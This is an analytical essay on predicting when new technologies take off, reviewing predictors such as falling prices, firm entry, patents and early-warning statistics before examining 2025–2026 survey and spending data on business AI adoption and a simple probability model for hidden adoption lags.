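The system is much better at clearing plants than at identifying invaders. In the top row, 694 plants pass and only one of them will invade. This suits a border official, because keeping out a harmless shrub costs little and an invasion can cost a great deal. But 97% of the plants the system stops would not invade, so an investor who picked technologies with an equally accurate test would lose money on nearly all of them.

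A species' record of invading other regions does not predict when it will take off in a new one, because a species that spread at once in one region may well have a lag in the next. If a shrub has overrun South Africa, gardeners in Australia have good reason to worry about planting it, but no good way to tell whether it will start spreading rapidly in five years or fifty. A plant that nobody has ever grown outside its native range has no such record.

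### Patents

Patents could in principle give an earlier warning than competing firms, because inventors apply for them before there is anything to sell. Bayus and colleagues measured how quickly the running total of patents grew before takeoff in each of their 30 markets. Markets where the total grew ten percentage points a year faster had a share of new firms about ten points higher, and markets with more new firms took off sooner. Patents grew faster before the jump in the number of firms than after it, which Bayus and colleagues took as evidence that invention attracts firms and not the reverse.

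Measuring growth from a running total is misleading here, as it was with herbarium specimens. Suppose inventors apply for ten patents every year. The total doubles between the first year and the second, but a trend fitted to twenty years gives growth of only about 14% a year. Markets with short waits before takeoff would therefore show faster patent growth even if inventors were equally active in every market. Bayus and colleagues also counted only applications that the patent office later granted, which a forecaster could not have identified at the time.

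Many patents can also be a sign that a problem is hard, as they were for the spark arresters on locomotives.

### Statistical early-warning signals

Some ecologists look for warnings in the way a population fluctuates. They theorize that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each month's figure resembles the previous month's more closely and the swings get larger.

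Suppose a population receives random shocks of the same typical size every month. If half of each month's deviation from the average carries over to the next, the variance of the population is 1.3 times the variance of the shocks. If 90% carries over, it is 5.3 times. An observer could therefore see the swings in the population grow before the average changed much.

In the best-known field test, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake in northern Michigan until its food web changed, and compared it with a similar, untouched lake nearby. In a 2011 paper they reported warning signals more than a year before the change was complete. They were testing the signals in advance, although they knew a change was likely because they were causing it. The next year, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that could shift purely by chance, and found that the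 ones that did shift often showed the supposed warning signals anyway. Studying only famous collapses would therefore make the signals look more reliable than they are.

The method should work for takeoffs only if a small population sits at a stable level that is gradually losing its stability. An insect population might behave this way as the climate warms if it is too sparse to grow but a trickle of new arrivals keeps it alive. The method would detect nothing in the earlier example of the product whose price falls by 10% a year, because no loss of stability comes before the takeoff. It also needs long and frequent records, but a product that takes off after six years has only six annual sales figures. Nobody appears to have used the method to predict a product's takeoff.

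### Signs tested in advance

*Looking ahead!* (Schmidt, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, collected 50 indicators that might predict when a new high-tech product will start to spread widely. Three researchers rated them, and 38 passed. Schmidt then interviewed four people about applying the approach to green hydrogen. The interviews can show whether they found it useful, but not whether it works. Using this many signs also makes false alarms likely. If each of the 38 had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there would be at least one in about 86% of years.

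The appliance maker Whirlpool provides the clearest case of a company using a takeoff model before it knew the outcome. In the 1990s it developed the Personal Valet, a cabinet that removed wrinkles and smells from clothes so that people could go to the dry cleaner less often. Tellis, Golder and Foster describe how Whirlpool used their model to guide its decisions about testing and launching the machine in *Predicting Sales Takeoff for Whirlpool's New Personal Valet* (2012, first published in 2004). They recommend the model for the period between launch and takeoff, when managers are least certain and must either give up on a product or keep funding it.

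*P&G-Whirlpool Skunkworks Cleans Your Smelly Shirts Fast* (2014) describes what was evidently the same machine, a wardrobe-sized cabinet that Whirlpool and the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) introduced in 2001. It cost as much as $1,200, took half an hour to freshen a shirt, and never took off. Whirlpool's own forecast would have used more than averages, but as a rough estimate, a typical postwar product launched in 2001 at $1,200 would have taken off in about 2007, when its price had fallen to about $760. Whirlpool had already tried again in 2005 with a collapsible garment bag, but shoppers walked past it without knowing what it was, and it also failed.

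In 2014 P&G and Whirlpool tried a third time, with the Swash, a smaller machine that took ten minutes. It cost $499, just below one of the three price points that Golder and Tellis had identified. Other signs were promising too. In P&G's research, 91% of Americans said that they regularly wore clothes more than once between cleanings, up from 76% in 2007. Some people who had tried a prototype at home stopped answering calls when it was time to give it back. One Whirlpool manager worried that the company could not make enough. The companies would not say how many they had sold.

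Keeping a free prototype shows that people like it, but not that they would pay $499 for it and find room for it in the bedroom. The survey has a similar weakness, because someone who is content to wear the same jeans all week may see no need for a machine to freshen them.

The Personal Valet never took off, an outcome that a model built on successful products cannot forecast. Such a model can only predict when takeoff will happen, and a company that trusted the predicted date could reasonably have read each disappointing year as part of the normal wait. One failed product cannot refute the model, though, because its forecasts are right only on average.

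The table compares the signs. Few researchers measured lead times directly, so those are rough.

| Sign | Evidence | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling price | Strong link in Golder and Tellis's successes, weak direct link in Bayus and colleagues' | Possibly years, but unreliable | Prices can fall for years before takeoff |
| Early sales | Same as for price | Short | Partly measures the takeoff itself |
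| New firms entering | Best predictor in 30 successful markets | Starts before sales rise; gap uncertain | The usual measure is higher whenever the wait is short |
| Fit with existing systems | Four substitutes among 15 energy technologies | Known at launch | Tiny sample; depends on how researchers classify products |
| Takeoff in other countries | 430 combinations of product and country | From a few years to decades | Useless if a product launches everywhere at once |
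| Plant invasive elsewhere | Screening rejected about 90% of major invaders in past cases | Known before introduction | Many false alarms, and no date |
| Patent growth | Linked to entry of firms in 30 successful markets | Before firms enter | Running totals grow fastest early on; some patents lead nowhere |
| Larger, slower fluctuations | Lake experiment | More than a year in the lake | Needs long records; no known test on products |

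## What AI adoption data show, and whether they could hide a lag

Estimates of the share of businesses that used AI in 2026 run from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths, mostly because researchers asked different people and counted different things as use. The growth of each figure matters more than its level for detecting a lag. If growth is slowing and the share is already high, takeoff has probably happened, but slow growth at a low share could mean a hidden lag.

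### The main surveys and why they disagree

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million employers outside farming (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). The bureau contacts a sixth of them every two weeks, so each firm's turn comes once every 12 weeks, and only about 10% reply. In the survey that closed on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of firms said they had used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share had reached 25.0% by the two weeks ending on 1 November, according to a running table of the bureau's results kept by the consultant Kent Applied (*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

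The headline figure gives a bakery with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce. Those large firms also use AI more. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but the share was 32% when they weighted firms by employment.

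Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, counts a customer as an AI adopter in any month when the customer pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts Ramp's index at 55.9% in September 2026, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts it at 56.8% in October. The index covers only Ramp's customers and misses free tools and AI features inside other software. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as more than half of all businesses.

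The highest figure comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 89% of the 1,719 people surveyed said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the survey provides little evidence about small firms.

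The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) found, from 3,503 telephone interviews, that 32% of UK businesses used AI in early 2026. The first round, a year earlier, found 16%, according to Technopolis, which helped run it. Interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, so the survey cannot detect AI that employees use unofficially, a limitation noted in DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* on the first round. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found similar levels in a separate survey in June 2026, when 35% of businesses with ten or more employees and 28% of smaller ones used AI.

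| Source | Population | Date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US employers | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | AI in any business function | 25.0% |
| Bonney and colleagues | US employers, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Kharazian | Ramp's US customers | October 2026 | Any payment for AI | 56.8% |
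| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | UK businesses | January to April 2026 | At least one AI technology | 32% |
| ONS | UK businesses with ten or more employees | June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18 to 64 | May 2026 | Generative AI for the job | 45% |

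Allen thinks the biggest reason for such gaps is probably that the surveys cover different mixes of firms and people, but this explains less than one might expect. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found in November 2025 that 78% of American workers were at firms that used AI. The Census figure from about the same time was 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap.

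The rest must come from factors such as question wording and who answers. Allen suggests that firms may report only substantial AI use in the Census survey, since the bureau originally designed its questions to capture that. Allen also suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to say they use AI.

### The Census question change of November 2025

EIG reports that the share of businesses telling the Census Bureau they used AI "in producing goods or services" rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The bureau then changed the question to ask about AI in "any of its business functions", and the next result was 17.3%.

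The old question was hard to answer. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not think of itself as producing goods. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November. Allen found that reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed, but by only 47% in professional services, where thinking and writing are the product.

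The new wording worked like a rise in recording effort, because firms report more AI use when the question is broader, even if nothing they do has changed. Joining the two series makes use appear to rise from 10% to 24.6% between September 2025 and early October 2026, an increase of almost 150%. Under the new question alone, use rose by 42% in 46 weeks.

The survey is easier to correct than herbarium records because the date its question changed is known, so calculating growth separately before and after that date is enough.

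Short runs of data can mislead even when the survey question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% to 12%, so adoption appeared to be slowing. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new question, use among those firms rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October.

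The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The new question defines the term as what people used to call AI. Reported use went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. If the earlier rise had continued, the last two figures would have been about 25.2% and 25.7%, so the new name may have lowered reported use by up to one percentage point. But single results have moved by more than that without any change of wording, so the difference may be only noise.

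### Growth before and after the break

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the first Census result for AI use as 3.7%, in September 2023. Allen reports that use rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. For the period since the change, the table averages six surveys at a time because it takes six to reach every group of firms.

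| Question | Period | Firms using AI | Annual rate of growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% | |
| | September 2024 | 5.7% | 55% |
| | September 2025 | 9.6% | 68% |
| Any business function | 12 weeks to 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | not comparable |
| | 12 weeks to 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 28% |
| | 12 weeks to 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 51% |
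| | 12 weeks to 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 65% |

Proportional growth rose under both survey questions, whereas it would fall on an ordinary S-curve. Each 12-week average is based on roughly 120,000 replies, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the change in 2026.

This looks like the end of a real but mild lag. Even at its slowest, AI use was growing by 28% a year, fast enough to double in under three years. American demand for fax machines accelerated far more sharply. Nobody noticed the change in AI use at the time. In May 2026 the Census Bureau described use as having "hovered between 17% and 20%" since December. Less than six months later, use was about a quarter higher than in early May.

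Other explanations are possible. The new question has existed for only a year, so nobody can yet check for a seasonal pattern. The bureau also draws a new sample of firms every year, and business owners may have become better at recognising AI in software they already had.

AI use may have accelerated similarly in Britain. According to the ONS, the share of businesses with ten or more employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, an average increase of about 48% a year. In the government's telephone survey, use doubled between early 2025 and early 2026. If both surveys are right, growth was faster than average that year, but comparing two different surveys provides only weak evidence.

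### Any use and paid use

Generative AI has clearly taken off among workers. The share of Americans using it at work rose from 31% to about 41% in the year to November 2025, a growth rate of 31%. Bick and colleagues then found a share of 45% in May 2026, which implies an annual growth rate of about 22%. Proportional growth would be expected to slow at this level if adoption were near the middle of an S-curve.

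Firms are at an earlier stage, at least by the Census count, but the share of workers at firms that use AI must be well above a quarter by now. Applying Allen's employment shares to the October AI use rates for each firm size in Willison's chart gives about 34%. That is probably too low, because the very largest firms tend to use AI most and employ the most people.

AI use still varies widely by industry. In May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI but only about 14% of retailers did, according to the Census Bureau. In early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms, even though cautious industries are expected to adopt last. Kent Applied found that nursing homes and similar facilities used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. A clinic may count as using AI even if it only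 uses it to write up notes.

Paid use has also taken off among Ramp's customers. Ramp's index rose by about two thirds of a percentage point in September and one point in October, so proportional growth is now between 15% and 25% a year. Slow growth when more than half of these customers have already adopted AI is consistent with a takeoff that is well past. This does not show that paid use has taken off among American businesses generally, because Ramp's customers are not typical. Free software is also common. In the UK, it is one of the most common ways retailers, manufacturers and restaurants get AI, according to the Office for National Statistics.

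The Ramp data also show that a forecaster could mistake one product's growth for a takeoff of the whole technology. The share of customers paying SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a single month, while the share paying for any AI hardly changed.

### How deeply people and firms use AI

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of their firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. These last two figures cover the executives' own use, not their staff's.

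Among ordinary workers, depth of use has barely changed. Bick and colleagues found that the average time users spend on generative AI at work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026. According to Allen, daily users made up 12% of American workers in November 2025. Their number had grown by 32% in a year, but the total number of users had grown almost exactly as fast, so roughly three in ten users were still daily users.

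A flat average can hide deepening use, though, because newcomers pull it down. Suppose users averaged four hours a week both when 31% of workers used AI and when 45% did. If the newcomers averaged only two hours, the original users' average must have risen from four hours to 4.9. Only a survey that follows the same people over time could show whether this is happening.

Firms, too, tend to use AI for only a few things. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 65% use it for three or fewer kinds of task. Two thirds use AI only to help with tasks that people still do.

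In the UK, the average number of AI technologies per adopting business rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6 in nearly three years. ONS says this is an imperfect measure, and a firm that ran everything on one language model would count as using only one technology. But when asked directly, only 10% of adopters said they used AI extensively, which also suggests that most use is limited.

McKinsey's respondents reported more change. The share whose organisations were scaling AI, meaning they had moved beyond trials, rose from 38% to 44% in a year, and the share using it in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56%. Both increases are modest. Of the surveys, McKinsey's has the most large organisations.

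So depth of use at the typical firm is growing slowly, if at all. That fits a hidden lag and lasting slow growth equally well. The learning effect that Bick and colleagues describe gives some reason to expect depth to rise, though perhaps only gradually.

### Why spending has grown faster than use

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than any of these measures. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its level a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

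Growth across the industry was slower but still fast. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks nearly 20,000 AI businesses that take payments through Stripe, capping each at 5% of the total so that no single company dominates. Their combined revenue rose by 103% in the year to 8 November 2026, while the median business grew by 41%.

Revenue can multiply while the typical user changes little because most of the money comes from very few customers. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses in Ramp's data provide 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in that top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI in October, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. If the top 1% doubled their spending and nobody else changed, revenue would rise by 80% and every adoption rate in this section would stay the same.

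These heavy spenders are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, and deep use has already taken off among them. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) gives their median spending for July. If that figure is comparable with the earlier one, their spending rose by 38% in three months. PYMNTS puts the typical company's July spending at less than one six-hundredth of the top group's, or about $12 per employee, so it seems to have risen by about a third. An increase of a few dollars per employee is unlikely to mean that a firm has reorganised its work.

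Spending is also an unreliable measure of use when prices are falling. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and the average price of a token fell by 21% in a month. Total AI spending rose by 1.65% in October. If that price applied to all of it, the number of tokens grew by about 29% in a single month. (Customers who switch to cheaper models also bring down the average price, but the most advanced models' share of spending rose slightly.)

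AI adoption might seem to be stalling if measured only by spending, but growing very quickly if measured only by tokens. Neither measures useful work, because a more capable model may use many more tokens on the same job.

Tedeschi found that revenue grew at an annual rate of about 80% over the 13 weeks to 8 November, down from 140% a few months before. This could be the normal slowing of an S-curve or the approach of a saddle, though sales are still rising so far.

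### Work delegated to agents

Agents can do hours of work in response to one instruction, so surveys that measure depth of use by asking people how long they spend using AI would miss most of that work.

In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. An organisation can be scaling agents in one function without using them for much of its work. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, but only 12% did so. Technology companies were an exception, with 31% scaling agents in software engineering.

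Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for agents that work without supervision. Such agents could run as much at weekends as on weekdays, so if they did most of the work, Sunday should account for about a seventh (14%) of the week's tokens. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

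That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not establish how much work people delegate. A programmer can set ten agents to work on Monday morning and check the results after lunch, all within office hours. The Sunday share is also a doubtful measure of autonomy. If ordinary use followed the same weekly pattern as card purchases, the figures would imply that round-the-clock agents consumed about 40% of tokens in late 2025 and none by the following summer. It seems more likely that a large share of early users were enthusiasts who worked at weekends, and that people with office hours joined them later.

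Spending by department gives a better clue. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October. But customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because companies were using chatbots to answer customers' questions. Unless total spending fell sharply, customer service departments were spending many times more in October than in June.

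Because AI spending is so concentrated, a few large firms could account for most of that jump. The jump still shows how quickly one kind of work can go from almost no AI spending to a substantial amount. Ramp has only just begun publishing figures by department, so we cannot tell whether AI spending on customer service went through a real lag or had been growing quickly from a tiny base all along.

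Delegated work has therefore taken off in software engineering. Elsewhere in large companies, its small share and fast growth suggest an apparent lag. In smaller organisations it has shown no growth, which could reflect either a hidden lag or lasting slow growth.

### Output and jobs

Most firms do not report that AI has affected their results. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but 37% credited it with some contribution to operating profit. That share was about the same as the year before, even though more organisations had moved beyond trials.

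The Census Bureau has asked firms twice how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% reported no change, and two years later 95.7% did, according to Tabarrok. Both times, about as many firms reported an increase as a decrease.

These surveys could easily miss small effects. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, which is less than half a percent a year. Sales per employee can change by far more than that when a firm wins or loses one big customer, so few executives would notice such a small effect. Those who answered "no impact" may have correctly ruled out a large effect without being able to tell whether there was a small one.

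Payment records seem to contradict the executives. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) linked Ramp's data to workforce records for more than 21,000 American firms and found that those that adopted AI increased employment by 10%. But expanding firms are probably more likely to buy new tools, so some of that growth might have happened without AI.

A hidden lag is hardest to rule out in the output data. Heavy spending with little measured benefit fits the early part of a productivity J-curve, but it also fits a technology that saves many people a little time and never does much more. The surveys of executives ended in January 2026, so they don't capture any effects of agents since then.

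### Use inside AI companies

None of these measures would reveal a takeoff inside the AI companies. A lab that uses its own models for research pays nobody for them, so Ramp and Stripe have no transaction to record. The Census survey counts the lab as one firm, and the lab would give the same answer no matter how much of its research AI does.

Surveys of workers also include too few lab employees to be useful here. If the leading labs employ 20,000 of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, a survey of 5,000 workers would include fewer than one lab employee on average. Epoch AI's estimate of computing capacity does include chips that labs use for their own research, but it cannot separate them from the chips that serve customers. Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research therefore requires figures from the labs.

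## How to allow for a lag in an AI forecast

American workers' use of generative AI has already taken off, so a forecast of how many people will use it hardly needs to allow for a hidden lag. But most firms use AI lightly, and a forecaster still has to judge whether and when they will use it for much more of their work. The signs that preceded takeoff in earlier products offer some help, although researchers tested most of them only on products that succeeded.

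### What the signs show in late 2026

AI of a given quality has become cheaper quickly. Epoch AI tracked the price of matching a fixed score on six benchmarks, or standard tests, over the three years to early 2025. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. At that pace, a price takes less than seven weeks to fall to 63% of its starting level, which is Golder and Tellis's average at takeoff, so that average is no use here.

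The decline looks slower on some other measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold a year on a harder set. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Prices of flagship models showed no clear trend, because models that reason at length cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't.

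Costs have therefore fallen little for a firm that always wants the best model, but sharply for one that needs only last year's quality. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the high cost of a new ability is temporary for this reason. Price probably doesn't keep use light at the typical firm anyway, since the median business in Ramp's data spent only about $16 per employee on AI in October.

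The number of new firms was the best predictor of takeoff in Agarwal and Bayus's 30 markets, but nobody appears to publish a yearly count of firms entering the AI market. The available substitutes are poor. Du's data include 318 models sold through OpenRouter, but one company can sell a dozen models. Stripe's index covers nearly 20,000 AI businesses, but many may only have put a new interface on another company's model. That costs far less than building a factory, so it is weaker evidence that well-informed people expect a takeoff.

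AI fits into some kinds of work much more easily than others. Several researchers have published "exposure scores", which predict the jobs and tasks that AI is most likely to affect. Bick and colleagues found that these scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual use among occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, possibly because many have modest technology skills. Use is lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment, where liability may also discourage it.

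Those two groups need different forecasts. If AI suits clerical work but clerks haven't learned to use it yet, their low use could well be a hidden lag. A chatbot can't bathe a patient, so low use in care work may last until somebody sells a good robot.

The most encouraging sign is the rapid spread of AI in software development. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with signs of AI agent use more than doubled from late 2025 to the following spring, and users of its Claude Code agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily, and a company figure that AI writes half of Google's new code.

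The takeoff of AI agents in programming shows that deep use is possible, much as a takeoff in Japan showed that a product could succeed somewhere. But the people who build AI agents are programmers, so they know what other programmers need. A takeoff in a field they know less well would be better evidence about the typical firm.

### What firms expect

Firms know their own plans, so their forecasts might reveal a takeoff early. The Census Bureau's survey asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the answers with what businesses reported six months later, using surveys from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first below expectations, then above them, and more recently close to them. The average error was within 2 percentage points, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary from the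 US Bureau of Economic Analysis, but accuracy varied greatly between industries.

Forecasting to within two percentage points is not very impressive when few firms use AI. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. About 3.7% of firms used AI at the time, so their forecast of the share was off by less than half a percentage point even though they overestimated its growth by nearly a factor of two. A forecaster who assumed no change would also have stayed within about two points until late 2025.

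The order of the errors is more useful than their size. Highfill and Samuels see a learning curve, in which businesses gradually got better at judging what they would do with AI. The middle stage, when adoption outran expectations, would also fit the end of a mild lag that firms did not see coming. By the last comparison the two had nearly met: just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21% were. Finance and professional services still underestimated their own growth. (Expectations from before November 2025 can't be checked against answers from after it, because the Census question changed.)

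Highfill and Samuels also examined whether early adopters got what they wanted, by comparing the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with how their industries developed later. Industries in which more firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services had faster productivity growth. Where firms wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth did not fall significantly. Highfill and Samuels suggest that structural change may still be at the planning stage, which is possible, but firms' plans sometimes produce no change.

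The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues thought AI would raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years, so they weren't expecting a takeoff. Nobody has yet been able to check three-year forecasts like these.

### Signs that suit a changing service poorly

Several of the signs assume a stable product, such as the dishwasher, which did much the same job in its tenth year on the market as in its first. But an AI subscription bought in January may run on a different model by June.

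Some predictors of when a product's sales will take off are hard to apply to AI. Hazard models start from the time since launch, but AI for office work could date from GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 or the first widely sold agents in 2025. The launch price is also hard to use, because the product sold at that price is no longer the one people want. Early AI subscriptions are weaker evidence of lasting use than early dishwasher sales were, because a firm can cancel a subscription the next month, while a family that bought a dishwasher had committed itself for years. Success abroad gives little warning of takeoff at home when a service launches in most countries on the same day.

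Fit with existing work was an appealing sign because forecasters could judge it the day a product went on sale. With AI, they have to judge it again after every major release. For example, an automatic switch in OpenAI's GPT-5 brought thinking models to people who had ignored them. New releases least affect two other signs, takeoff in a leading segment and firms' own expectations, because both concern what people do with AI, whichever product they use.

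### Extending the current curve

The simplest way to forecast is to fit an S-curve to the data so far and extend it. The Census 12-week average for the share of firms using AI rose from 17.9% in late January 2026 to 23.3% in early October. A logistic curve through those two figures reaches 56% by October 2029 if every firm will eventually use AI, and 43% if only half ever will. Both curves fit the two figures exactly, so we can't tell from the data which ceiling is right. Neither curve can reproduce the acceleration during 2026, because proportional growth on a logistic curve always falls.

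Extending the current trend works well once something has taken off. In 2009, it would have forecast solar power better than the official projection did, but it would have missed the takeoff of the fax machine. It is almost no use for forecasting depth of AI use. The average time that users spend on AI at work stayed level from late 2024 to May 2026, so the method would only predict that it stays level.

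### Using past technologies as a reference class

A reference class is a group of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting estimate. Ortt's 53 high-tech products took an average of 16 years to go from first demonstration to large-scale diffusion. Applied to AI, that average gives a date of 2038 if the lag is counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, but 1972 if it is counted from the Dartmouth conference of 1956. The class also contains only successes, so it can't be used to estimate whether a takeoff will come.

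It can still help estimate how long a lag lasts if the lag does end. If the chance of takeoff is the same every year, the average lag in years is one divided by that chance. Golder and Tellis's postwar products took six years on average to take off, which corresponds to a chance of about 17% a year. Ortt's average corresponds to 6%, and Bento and Wilson's 22 years to between 4% and 5%. These figures are rough but better than a guess, and the method below requires an annual chance of takeoff.

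### Mixing scenarios with a yearly chance of takeoff

In the third method, the forecaster estimates separately whether there is a hidden lag and, if there is, how soon it would end. The method also needs a checkable definition of takeoff, such as a doubling within a year of the share of working hours in which employees of typical firms use AI.

Suppose the chance of a hidden lag is $p$ and the yearly chance that it ends is $h$. If there is no hidden lag, assume that no takeoff comes. The chance of takeoff within $T$ years is then

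$$p\left[1-(1-h)^T\right]$$

With $p = 30\%$ and $h = 15\%$, the chance that a lag lasts at least three years is $0.85^3$, or about 61%. The chance of takeoff within three years is therefore $0.30 \times (1 - 0.61)$, or about 12%. Both inputs are invented, and nobody has measured either for AI.

Each year without a takeoff should lower the estimate. After $n$ flat years, the chance that there is still a hidden lag is

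$$\frac{p(1-h)^n}{p(1-h)^n+(1-p)}$$

For five flat years, the factor is 0.85⁵, or 0.44, so the numerator is 0.13 and the denominator is 0.83. The chance of a hidden lag has fallen from 30% to 16%, and the chance of takeoff in the following three years has fallen from 12% to 6%.

| Chance of a hidden lag | Yearly chance that it ends | Takeoff within three years | Chance of a hidden lag after five flat years |
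|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| 30% | 15% | 12% | 16% |
| 60% | 15% | 23% | 40% |
| 30% | 5% | 4% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| 30% | 1% | 1% | 29% |

Doubling the first input doubles the chance of takeoff. The second has two effects. A forecaster who thinks lags end quickly should expect a takeoff sooner, but should also give up sooner if none arrives.

A sign can change either $h$ or $p$. Falling prices might raise $h$. A sign that there is a hidden lag at all should raise $p$, by an amount that depends on how much more often the sign appears in hidden lags than in failures. Australia's weed questions flag about 90% of future invaders and about 30% of other plants, a ratio of three to one. A sign with that ratio would raise $p$ from 30% to 56%. We can't calculate such a ratio from the marketing studies because they left out the failures.

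Poor measurement makes flat survey data weaker evidence against a hidden lag. If surveys would miss a quarter of takeoffs, for instance because employees hand work to agents and report few hours of use, five flat years of data lower the chance of a hidden lag to 20% instead of 16%.

A forecast that allows for a lag should give a separate figure for each scenario instead of a single average. Suppose AI will do 4% of the work at typical firms in three years if there is no takeoff, and 15% if there is. With a 12% chance of takeoff, the average is 5.3%, which matches neither scenario. A manager deciding how many people to train would do better to plan for 4% and know what to do if the figure is 15%.

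### Why a lag claim has to risk something

Some people who expect a lag treat each disappointing year as part of it, which amounts to using a very small $h$ in the formula. If $h$ is 1% a year, five flat years lower the probability of the claim only from 30% to 29%. But the chance of takeoff within three years is then less than 1%, so the claim gives nobody a reason to prepare. Because $h$ determines both results, anyone who says that a takeoff is likely soon must accept flat years as evidence against it.

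A forecast can reasonably include a lag, but the lag needs a fixed end date. For example, someone might argue that firms need ten years to reorganise, and that the yearly chance of rapid spread starting is zero until then and 15% afterwards. Ten flat years would not count against this view, but five more would lower its probability from 30% to 16%. If its supporters extend the lag to fifteen years when the tenth year ends, the claim becomes useless for forecasting because no flat period can ever count against it.

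### How published forecasts treat delay

Most published forecasts include a delay, but few give a probability that it will end in a given year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) at least lists the pace of adoption as a source of disagreement separate from how capable AI becomes. It names organisational friction, the work of connecting AI to existing systems, and cost as factors that could slow adoption.

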